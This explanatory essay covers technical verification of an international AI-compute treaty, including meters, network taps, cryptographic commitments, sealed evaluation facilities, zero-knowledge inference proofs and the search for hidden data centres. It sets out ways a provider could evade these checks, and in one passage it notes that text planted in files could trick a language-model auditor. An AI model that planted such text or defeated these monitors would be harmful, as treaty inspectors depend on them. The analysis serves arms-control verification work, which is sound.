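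Inspectors could repeat the work on the same type of chip or simulate that chip in software. They don't need to trust the chip if it has no access to the recorded answer, because it then can't copy that answer.

### What engineers have built

In August 2026, TIME reported on the small group of engineers working on this technology (Perrigo 2026, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*). Several of the parts exist, but the complete system exists only as a design.

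| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Current probes | Tested on single accelerators |
| Optical splitters and ordinary network taps | On sale, and in use at stock exchanges |
| Hashing of fast network links | Prototype tested with artificial traffic |
| Gateway that also cleans the traffic | Design, with a slow software simulation |
| Exact reruns | Possible under fixed conditions |

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design tested whether a 32-core server could hash everything arriving on a link of 400 gigabits per second. The server kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, which the company considers realistic, but fell behind with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached only about 162 gigabits per second.

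The two fastest methods, the only ones that kept up with 1,500-byte packets, may not suit a treaty. Both use a secret key and are not designed to resist someone who knows it. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the provider has to recompute the hashes to make sure nothing else is leaking, so it would need the key. It might then be able to invent different traffic that produces the same hashes. BLAKE3, an ordinary hash function with no secret key, kept up only with 9,000-byte packets.

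Reprogrammable chips may solve this problem. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a chip costing about $4,000 could apply a strong public hash function to roughly 410 gigabits per second, using only 13% of its circuits. In their worst case, a data centre sends out about 320 gigabits per second, so one chip would be enough for the hashing. Amodo Design plans to explore this approach but has not yet reported results.

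The part of the gateway that cleans the traffic is less developed. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, some 10,000 times slower than Amodo Design's link. Other researchers have built similar equipment that runs at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed looks achievable. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Security specialists would then need to try to defeat it.

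If governments signed a treaty tomorrow, they could install electricity meters fairly quickly but would have to wait for most of the other measurement tools. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a review by a self-described non-expert, argues that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that these tools would allow them to reopen. That seems right for a strict ban between rivals. A high limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, since even a rough energy balance should reveal a run using 8% of a large fleet.

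### What would get past the instruments?

Even the simplest measurements would make it hard for a provider that cuts corners to hide its sloppy records. A usage meter that missed one hour in ten, or a big internal job that nobody had labelled, would leave a large gap in the energy balance. Such a provider is unlikely to install secret power cables to hide the gap. If it accepted a shell company's false account of its work, however, the energy balance would not reveal the lie, because the electricity would match the bill. Current probes might show that a customer who claimed to be doing inference was training a model.

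A provider determined to deceive inspectors would make the energy balance add up by recording the forbidden run as inference for a friendly customer, or by running it so slowly that it stayed within the 2% error. To catch this, inspectors need probes or taps that show what kind of work the machines are doing. The provider would try to corrupt the reference recording or find a cable without a tap, and would have to keep doing so for months. Cankaya's working paper argues that this favours inspectors, because a cheat who needs secrecy fails if any one of several checks catches it once. However, the cheat could blame a single strange reading on a fault, so both sides would need to agree in advance how to investigate such readings.

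A government could help a provider deceive inspectors at the data centre itself. It could lay an unmetered power line before they arrived, declare one hall a military secret, or find a pretext to send them away for a week. Cankaya's paper assumes that a government may be working with all its companies, and concludes that guards, cameras and random inspections are necessary for the foreseeable future. With these measures in place, the state would find it much harder to falsify readings from the inspectors' own instruments than bank statements or company registers. The instruments would still be of no use at a data centre that the state had never declared.

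## Can records be checked without exposing customers and trade secrets?

A host that fears espionage would probably worry most about taps on its network cables, but even plain usage records would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

### What a full log would give away

Suppose inspectors received the example provider's entire log. They would learn from the entry for customer 4417 who rented 1,024 accelerators on 3 March and at what negotiated price. A year of entries would reveal much more. If an AI developer's use jumped from 1,000 accelerators to 20,000 in June, a rival who saw the log could guess that a large new model was on its way. If the customer were a defence ministry, the log would show how much computing the armed forces rely on and in which building. The idle hours would show how much spare capacity the country could call on in a crisis.

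Logs may also contain personal data, such as the names and email addresses of the engineers who started each job. A foreign intelligence service could use these to decide whom to bribe or hack. Replacing customers' names with numbers would help, but probably not enough. Anyone who knows when a company released its last three models could try to identify its number by looking for the customer whose computer use peaked shortly before each release.

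### Why an honest host might refuse

States sometimes keep inspectors out for reasons other than hiding a violation. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared they would expose his security services and help foreign powers attack his regime. The US and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 and found none of the weapons stockpiles they had expected. Harack and colleagues also note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to learn a lot about civilian biotechnology companies, potentially including their trade secrets.

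This makes a refusal hard to interpret, because a host hiding a forbidden run would cite the same legitimate concern about espionage as a host with nothing to hide.

Inspection conflicts most with confidentiality when inspectors can't get the information they need without also seeing a lot of other information. A method that revealed only whether the state had complied would avoid this conflict. Several techniques come fairly close, but each makes it harder for inspectors to notice something they weren't looking for.

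### Opening only a few records

The simplest technique is selective opening, in which the provider commits to all its records, for instance with the root of a Merkle tree, and later reveals only a few of them to inspectors. Cankaya's design keeps even encrypted copies of the records on site, presumably because a foreign agency could store them until it found a way to decrypt them.

An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short record well. If the provider has 10,000 customers, and a day's record can show any whole number of hours up to 2.4 million, there are only 24 billion possible records. A single graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second, so an inspector could try every possibility in under a minute and see which one matched. The provider therefore has to add a long random number, known as a salt, to each record before hashing it, and reveal the salt only when it opens the record.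 If the provider hashes each field separately, with a different salt for each, it can also show that a job used 1,024 accelerators for 24 hours without naming the customer.

Cankaya calculates that if inspectors open 1,000 random records and all are true, they can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of the log is false. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 0.3% of the example provider's log is 2.6 million accelerator-hours a year, too few for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

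Small customers would lose almost no privacy, but large ones would lose more. A customer that used 8% of the fleet would account for about 80 of the 1,000 records, enough for inspectors to see roughly how its use rose and fell over the year.

If inspectors could choose any records they wanted, they could ask for everything belonging to the defence ministry, so the host would probably insist on random selection. Cankaya suggests that the provider could publish broad labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download". Inspectors could then choose a type of work without knowing whose it was. The labels would be unverified until someone opened the records behind them.

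Sampling is good at detecting widespread falsehood but poor at finding a single suspicious record. Someone browsing the whole log might notice a job on a machine that the provider had reported as scrapped. If that job had one record among the day's 144 million, inspectors who opened 1,000 records at random would almost certainly miss it. And if the provider kept the name and address fields closed, ten shell companies at one address would look like ten ordinary customers.

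### Adding up figures that nobody can read

Sometimes inspectors need only a total. In its April accounts, the example provider said that customers had rented 51 million accelerator-hours. Suppose three customers rented 12, 20 and 19 million of these, and the provider wants to prove that the three figures add up to 51 million without revealing any of them.

It can do this with additive commitments, such as those that the cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. To commit to a figure *x*, the provider picks a secret random number *r* and calculates

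*C* = *g*^*x* × *h*^*r* (mod *p*)

Here *p* is a public prime, and *g* and *h* are public numbers. Multiplying two commitments adds the figures inside them, because *g*^12 × *g*^20 = *g*^32. The random numbers add in the same way.

With the toy values *p* = 107, *g* = 4 and *h* = 9, and usage in millions of hours, the provider would get:

| Customer | Hidden figure | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
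| A | 12 | 5 | 89 |
| B | 20 | 7 | 47 |
| C | 19 | 8 | 79 |
| Total | 51 | 20 | 41 |

The provider gives inspectors the three commitments (89, 47 and 79) and the two totals (51 and 20). The inspectors multiply the commitments to get 330,457, which leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 107. They then calculate 4^51 × 9^20 (mod 107) and also get 41, so the totals match the commitments.

The commitment 89 reveals nothing about customer A, because any figure from 0 to 52 would produce 89 with the right random number. With numbers of realistic size, the hidden figure would stay secret however powerful the inspectors' computers became. The inspectors' protection against cheating by the provider is less lasting. With numbers as small as these, the provider could easily find a second figure that fits the same commitment. With a prime hundreds of digits long, it couldn't do so on today's computers,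 but it might on a large quantum computer. The two sides should also choose *h* together, because a provider that knew which power of *g* equals *h* could cheat immediately.

The provider could also cheat by including a negative figure. If a fourth customer had used 7 million hours for a forbidden run, the provider could invent a fifth customer with −7 million hours, and the total would still be 51 million.

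A range proof prevents this by showing that a hidden figure lies between two limits. The provider writes the figure in binary, so Customer B's 20 becomes 10100, and commits to each digit separately. The provider then proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits combine to give the original commitment. Five binary digits can represent only the numbers from 0 to 31, so the figure can't be negative.

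The provider can prove that a digit is 0 or 1, without revealing which, by answering two mathematical challenges, one for each value. It may choose one of the challenges itself, which makes that answer easy to fake. It can't control the other challenge, and can answer it only if the digit has the matching value. Inspectors check both answers but can't tell which one the provider faked.

The same method can show that no customer exceeded a limit. At the example accelerator's peak rate, a customer with 27 million hours or fewer can't have reached 10^26 FLOP, even at 100% utilisation. So the provider also proves that 27 − *x* fits into five binary digits. This is 7 for customer B, which fits, but it would be −2 for a customer with 29 million hours, and the provider couldn't produce the proof. Inspectors can compute the commitment to 27 − *x* from the original commitment, so the provider can't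 substitute a different number.

These techniques need few computing resources and are already in use. The cryptocurrency Monero uses them to confirm that payments with hidden amounts balance, and a modern range proof for one figure is less than a kilobyte.

The drawback is that inspectors learn only the answer to the question they asked. Ten shell companies with 6.9 million hours each would all pass the range proof, and inspectors would not see that their figures were suspiciously similar. Invented figures would also pass if they added up, so inspectors would still have to compare the total with their own measurements.

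### A sealed facility inside the data centre

Inspectors can't tell from adding up hours whether a job recorded as inference was really training. They need some way to examine the job itself, including the model and the customer's data. Warhead inspections posed a similar problem, because measurements that could confirm a warhead was genuine could also reveal design secrets. Engineers developed systems such as CIVET, which analyses the radiation readings internally and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

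Cankaya proposes a sealed evaluation facility that would do the same for computing. It might fill only three server racks inside the provider's own data centre, cut off from every other network. A check would go roughly like this:

1. Inspectors send in the hashes of the records they want to check.
2. The provider supplies the matching data and the details needed to rerun the job.
3. Optical splitters copy all of this to three separate sets of machines. The provider trusts one set, the inspectorate trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
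4. Each set confirms that the data match the hashes, reruns the job and applies the agreed test, such as whether the job was training.
5. The machines compare their answers. If all three agree, the answer goes to both sides. If they disagree, no answer leaves and an investigation begins.

The three sets should come from different manufacturers and share as little software as possible, because a flaw common to all of them could invalidate the comparison. If a job passes, inspectors might receive only the hashes they asked about. If it fails, they would receive the hashes of the suspicious data.

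The inspectors' machines would handle the provider's most valuable secrets, so the host would worry about what they could send out. Questions would therefore reach the machines through a one-way link, an optical fibre with a laser at the outer end and a light sensor but no laser at the inner end. The provider could also watch the fibre for light travelling outward.

Answers would leave by another fibre. A machine rigged to leak data might hide it in tiny variations in its light or in the timing of its message. The provider's equipment would remove these variations by reading each answer and sending it again with a different laser, at a time the provider chose. A splitter would return a copy to the inspectors' machines so they could check that the provider hadn't changed the answer.

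One leak is especially hard to close. The inspectors' machine could be designed to give a wrong answer whenever a particular bit of an encryption key is 1. The three sets would then disagree and no answer would come out, but inspectors could infer the bit from the missing answer. Cankaya would set a limit on such failures and treat any more as suspicious. Even rare failures could be useful to a spy, because the machine could be designed to fail on a particular question, and the position of a single failure among 1,000 questions could convey about ten bits.

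The host can read everything that inspectors send in, as it could with a seismic station, so it would learn what they were testing for and might disguise its next run. Harack and colleagues think at least some test data must stay secret. They would run the tests in a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected but neither could see into. But the records would then have to leave the host's territory, and many governments would refuse.

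An AI auditor could look for a wider range of problems than a fixed test. In an experimental protocol Cankaya describes, a language model reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions would reveal no more than 250 bytes. However, a provider could plant text in the files to trick the auditor.

With either kind of test, inspectors would find only what the agreed software looked for. They could recheck old records with better software only if the host agreed to run it. Engineers also have much to work out before they could build such a facility. Cankaya's paper leaves open how to install the machines securely, how to power them and how much leakage the two sides should tolerate.

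### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, of which the range proof is a simple example, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a provider could also prove that a particular model gave a particular answer, without inspectors having to put any machines near its data. Cankaya treats such proofs as a "plan B" that could replace the sealed facility if they become practical enough.

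Proofs that a model ran correctly used to be extremely slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster prototype, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It can then prove that each answer came from those weights.

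Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. One H100 accelerator could prove about 110 tokens a second, using 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. Anyone can then check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, without seeing the weights.

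Proving that the declared model produced every answer would take far too much computation, but inspectors could ask for proofs for a random sample. Suppose the provider has already committed to all its answers, and inspectors then choose 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each. A single H100 could produce the proofs in about eight hours, and checking them would take about 14 hours. If all the proofs were valid, inspectors could be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the answers came from a different model.

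FlashProve is still a prototype. It limits requests to 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), far too few for an AI agent that works for hours. Anthropic warns that its paper, its formally checked protocol and its running code may not match exactly. It used the proof language Lean to verify a program that checks FlashProve's proofs, but not the program that creates them. A bug in the unverified program could leak the weights, which should worry the host more than the inspectors. Standard proof systems for AI models also require the provider to reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which may be a trade secret.

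The main limitation for a treaty is that FlashProve doesn't prove that the provider reported all its computer use. A provider could produce valid proofs for every answer from an approved chatbot while training a forbidden model in the next hall. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

Inspectors would also need to account for the hardware's capacity. Suppose a hall of 10,000 accelerators can produce 1.7 trillion tokens a day, and the provider's records show 1.2 trillion. About 30% of its capacity is unexplained, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in around three months. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) likewise pairs zero-knowledge proofs with measures to account for undeclared computation. Lui also notes that methods for checking inference could support a complete pause on training.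 A treaty that allowed training up to a limit would need checks on the training itself, which are arguably harder to build.

Zero-knowledge proofs would give inspectors less chance of noticing something unexpected than the other techniques would, because inspectors would see no data. They would learn only that one agreed statement was true, and the proof would not show whether they had chosen the wrong statement to check.

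### When inspectors need to see more

Because these methods hide so much, a treaty should specify when inspectors may see more. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing investigations, which would continue until they could tell whether a problem came from a technical fault or deliberate cheating. Suppose the provider can't produce a range proof for one customer in April. Inspectors might first see that customer's total hours, then have the sealed facility examine some of the customer's jobs, and finally learn the customer's name and visit the site. The provider's other customers would lose no privacy.

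A careful cheat would pass every agreed test and never trigger an investigation, so the treaty should also let inspectors open a few records they choose each year without giving a reason. Hosts would dislike this and might reasonably ask to exempt a few military customers. But a cheat could then record its forbidden run under an exempt customer's name, so inspectors would still need some limit on how much computing those customers could use.

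## Which checks still hold if the host government helps to deceive?

Besides exempting military customers, a government can help a provider hide a run by ordering other people to back up the provider's story. Suppose the example provider trains a forbidden model with 10^26 FLOP, which takes 69 million accelerator-hours, or about 7,900 accelerators for a year. Acting alone, the provider can falsify its logs, tell its staff what to say and perhaps recruit a customer. With the government's help, it can also have ten new companies claim the hours, a bank confirm their payments and an audit firm approve the accounts. The government can threaten any employee who objects. If the country designs its own accelerators, the government can also have the chip designer sign firmware that undercounts use.

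Inspectors who compared all this evidence would find that it agreed perfectly. Computer security usually relies on trusting someone involved, such as the chip's designer or the customer. But Baker and colleagues assume that designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users may all collude against the inspectors, which rules out many of the usual methods.

### Who would have to lie

Documents from domestic banks, customers and auditors are weak evidence if the government can dictate their contents. A tamper-evident log still depends on the provider having recorded the truth in the first place, and attestation depends on the companies behind the chip being trustworthy.

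The same kinds of evidence are much more trustworthy when they come from abroad, because a host government can't easily order a Brazilian customer or a Taiwanese chip factory to lie. But it can choose which customers appear in the records, and would naturally choose domestic ones.

The inspectorate can own the electricity meters, current probes, network taps and machines used for reruns. To falsify their readings, the government would have to tamper with guarded equipment or change what the equipment measures. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that more physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. That seems right, although the host government can still restrict physical access through its control of visas and roads.

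### Three places to hide the run

The provider could attribute the run to compliant customers, record the machines as idle, or use an undeclared data centre. The table shows whether each check would be likely to expose the run if all the equipment worked as designed, which is an optimistic assumption for the counters and taps.

| Check | Booked to obedient customers | Recorded as idle | Run at an undeclared site |
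|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | No | No | No |
| Attestation with a protected usage counter | No | Yes, unless the host controls the chip's maker | Only if registered chips are missing |
| Audit | Only through foreign customers | Perhaps, in a surprise visit | Only through foreign delivery records |
| Electricity meter | No | Probably | No |
| Network taps | Yes, with recomputation | Yes, if they are inside the data centre | No |
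| Recomputation | Yes, with taps | No | No |

The host government could have ten domestic companies falsely claim 6.9 million hours each. The machines really were busy, so the log, the bills and the electricity use would all match the claims. A usage counter would match too, because it counts operations without showing who ordered them.

The companies would find it harder to produce the work they claim to have done. If they say they were answering users' questions, the answers should have left the building. For example, 7,900 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second would send out more than a trillion tokens a day. Inspectors could use taps to check whether this traffic existed, and rerun a random sample to see whether the declared model had produced it. If the provider had used a much smaller model to save computation, the reruns would give different answers.

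Baker and colleagues describe ways a provider could make a small job look like a big one. It could submit nearly the same work many times, design a model whose answers it can predict with little computation, or pad a program with calculations that never run. Inspectors could limit duplicates and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues think padding would be the hardest of these to catch.

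The ten companies could instead claim that each had trained its own model with 10^25 FLOP. Each stretch of training would be genuine and would pass if inspectors reran it, but the second company's model would start where the first company's finished. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that every run started from random values, or else count the operations used to train the model it started from.

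The reruns have to take place on machines the host can't influence. Scher and Thiergart call a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Inspectors also have to keep their random choices secret until the provider has committed to its results. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a test that uses a random probe to check the product of two matrices. A cheat who didn't know the probe could hide an error of at most 0.1% in 16-bit arithmetic, but when the researchers knew the probe, they got a result that was half wrong past the check.

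Even a perfect electricity meter is of little use when the machines are already busy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a trusted meter could not rule out if the operator tried to fool it. On an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers involved. An operator could do its declared work at the low end of that range and use the saved energy for hidden work.

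If declared work takes up a share *h* of the chip's capacity, their measurements imply that the hidden work could be as large as the smaller of

2.14*h* + 0.26 and 2(1 − *h*)

The first expression is the energy limit and the second is the time limit. The 2 appears because hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast. In the worst case, *h* = 0.42, both limits are about 1.16, so the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity in 16-bit arithmetic.

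This bound is deliberately cautious, and the hidden operations in the measurements only multiplied zeros, which would not train anything. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. With all the extra restrictions they considered, including reruns of the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%, which is still 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year at the example provider. The 2% error in the example energy balance is therefore too optimistic if the provider can choose jobs that make the meter readings misleading.

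**Idle machines.** When *h* is zero, the formula gives 0.26. If the example accelerator behaved like an A100, the provider would need about 12,200 supposedly idle accelerators to hide the run from the meter, even using 8-bit arithmetic on zeros. In April, it reported the equivalent of about 7,600, which would be too few. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the power drawn by idle chips, which ranged from 63 to 96 watts depending on what they had just been doing. A treaty could remove this uncertainty by requiring the provider to switch off machines that will be idle for long, since they should then draw no power.

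Recomputation can't detect an undeclared run because inspectors have no declared job to rerun. Taps on outside cables might also miss the run until someone moved the finished model. Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for hidden transmitters to physical security. A slow transmitter might not matter much, because sending a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years.

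The state's best option is to use an undeclared site, because all six checks mainly examine places that inspectors know about. The main signs that could still point to such a site are a registered chip that stops responding or a foreign delivery record for chips that never reached a declared facility.

Baker and colleagues argue that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will look for that part. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching false bookings, 80% for false idle time and 30% for an undeclared site, a state could use the undeclared site and face only a 30% chance of being caught. It could also split the run among all three methods, so inspectors should investigate gaps well below 10^26 FLOP in each.

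### When a second check adds nothing

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares imperfect checks to slices of Swiss cheese, stacked so that one slice covers the holes in another. If a bank statement, a customer's records and an audit each had an independent 30% chance of missing a hidden run, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if one government dictated the contents of all three, it could make them all miss the run, and together they would give no more protection than one check it had already defeated.

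Copies of the same equipment have this problem too. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* gives the example of two graphics cards whose results agree to the last bit and would still agree if someone corrupted both in the same way.

The inspectors' own instruments can also fail together, because they all need access to the site. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government can blind all of them, perhaps by closing the building after a staged fire, and that otherwise each instrument independently has a 30% chance of missing the run. Two instruments would both miss it 27% of the time overall, and four would all miss it 21% of the time. Adding more could never bring this below 20%. Requiring the accelerators to stay off whenever the instruments are off would be better than adding instruments.

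Technical checks and whistleblowers work well together because defeating the checks involves more people who could report the deception. A state that wanted to tamper with thousands of chips would need hardware specialists to find a method and technicians to carry it out. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the US had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. With so few, inspectors might be able to offer many of them a safe way to report.

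### Would a modest chance of detection be enough?

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss from being caught and *G* is the gain from cheating, the adversary is deterred when

*p* × *L* > *G*

If a state would lose five times as much by being caught as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 20% should be enough to deter it. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that a cheating state can fail by making one mistake in treaty verification, as a defender can in ordinary cybersecurity.

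Inspectors are more likely to notice a longer training run because they have more time to detect it. If they have a 5% chance of noticing the run each month, they have a 46% chance over a year.

The argument is much weaker against a state that doesn't mind being caught late. If its leaders expect the finished model to give them a decisive military advantage, they may think *G* is enormous and that nobody will dare to punish them. Wasil and colleagues want warnings to arrive before a cheat has gained any meaningful advantage. Suppose inspectors need three months to investigate and get other governments to act. Then only detection in the first nine months of the run would be useful, and the chance of that is 37%. If the state finished in 90 days by using four times as many accelerators, inspectors would have no chance of detecting the run in time unless its larger size made it easier to notice.

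A state can also blame a detection on a malfunction. If it can explain away two out of three detections, the 37% falls to 14%, and the penalty would have to be more than seven times the gain. It could experiment with its own copy of the monitoring equipment until it found a failure that looked innocent.

That excuse should become less convincing each time the state uses it. Suppose honest data centres average two unexplained faults a year. If the faults are independent, an honest site would have nine or more in a given year only about once in 4,000 years. The two sides would first need trials at honest sites to measure the normal rate. They should also agree on how many faults automatically lead to an inspection, so that inspectors don't have to prove that any single fault was deliberate.

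The covert-adversary argument seems sound for a state that values the treaty and hopes for a small advantage. It offers little reassurance about a state that expects a single run to make the treaty irrelevant. Inspectors can't be sure which kind of state they face, so they need a high chance of detecting very large runs early, even if a modest chance is enough for smaller violations.

### From a query to a challenge inspection

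Most alarms from a single check would probably be false. Suppose one provider in 100 hides a run each year, and a check catches 80% of cheats but also wrongly flags 5% of honest providers. Among 10,000 providers, it would flag 80 cheats and 495 honest ones, so only 14% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent check were equally accurate, 72% of the providers flagged by both would be cheats.

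Baker and colleagues therefore suggest a series of increasingly serious responses. Suppose hall 7 used 6% more electricity in March than its records can explain:

1. Inspectors ask the provider for an explanation. Arms control treaties have often had a permanent commission of experts for such questions, so that a query doesn't have to become a public accusation.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors check more of hall 7's records, rerun more of its jobs and interview more of its staff.
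3. They ask for more revealing information. The provider's own employees could examine the confidential files first, with inspectors reading them only if that didn't settle the matter.
4. They demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a place they choose, whether or not the state has declared it.
5. If they suspect that a dangerous run is still under way, they can demand that some or all of the machines stay off during the investigation.

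If each of these steps took a month, a 90-day run would be over before inspectors demanded the visit. The treaty should therefore set a short deadline for each step and let inspectors skip straight to a visit when the evidence is strong.

A mistaken shutdown could cost the example provider up to $4.8 million a day in lost rentals at $2 an hour, or $144 million over 30 days. Repeated false alarms would also make it easier for a guilty state to dismiss a true one, and rivals might accuse each other just to get a look inside. A treaty might address these problems by compensating providers for shutdowns that turn out to be unjustified and limiting how many challenges each state can make in a year.

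Inspectors would also have to decide whom to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest making providers and governments report violations they discover, because they should usually notice them before foreign inspectors do. A government that failed to report an obvious violation would look complicit. Failure to report a run on 7,900 accelerators at a major company would be reasonable evidence of complicity, but weaker evidence if the company hid the run well.

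If the state refuses to cooperate, the treaty could treat the refusal as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may also take a refusal as a sign of something worse. An honest state might refuse because it fears espionage, so it should be able to propose another way to answer the inspectors' question by the same deadline.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Very few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each new one at the factory and follow it to a declared facility. If this worked, inspectors would need to search only for chips made before the treaty.

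Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need less than 1% of those chips. A state could also make chips at home, so inspectors would need access to its factories.

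Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites because they need large cooling systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates each site's capacity by combining satellite images of this equipment with permits and hardware specifications. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 MW. This figure rests on one study, in which software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

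At 1.4 kW per accelerator, the hidden run would draw about 11 MW, so satellites would have a good chance of finding the site if nobody tried to conceal it. If the state took two years, it would need half as many accelerators and 5.5 MW, and the site might not need the cooling towers that reveal larger ones. Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could also build underground or pump the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

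Satellite evidence is mainly useful for deciding where to send inspectors. It can help locate a data centre, but Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of one may not reveal who uses it or how much, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes inspecting any site that uses an unusual amount of power. It says a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines would be visible from space. It also says states will probably share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence.

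A site drawing 11 MW would be much less conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines can have similarly steady demand. The host government could also falsify the grid's records or put the data centre inside a power station. Inspectors should therefore follow up unusual readings without taking normal ones as reassurance.

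A state could also spread training over many small sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that this would require tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians who might report it.

Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies can gather information without the host's permission, but they may be unwilling to reveal how they got it. Other states would then have to take an accusation on trust, so a tip is more useful if it leads inspectors to evidence that every state can see.

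An undeclared data centre involves builders, electricians and suppliers as well as AI researchers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. If 300 people knew about a hidden run and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 95%. If the state instead used 50 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.2% chance of reporting it, that chance would fall to about 10%. The number of people needed will probably fall as AI does more of the engineering.

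A government that watches its citizens closely could block an ordinary hotline. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors secure. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the government couldn't tell who had talked. Inspectors could ask a technician whether the racks listed as idle in March really were, without asking for trade secrets. Rewards and asylum might persuade more people to speak, but threats against their families could still keep them silent.

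A tip about an undeclared site would be most useful if inspectors could reach the site quickly. The hidden run would use about 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and removing them would take far longer than stopping a program. While inspectors waited for permission to enter, other governments could watch by satellite for trucks leaving the site.
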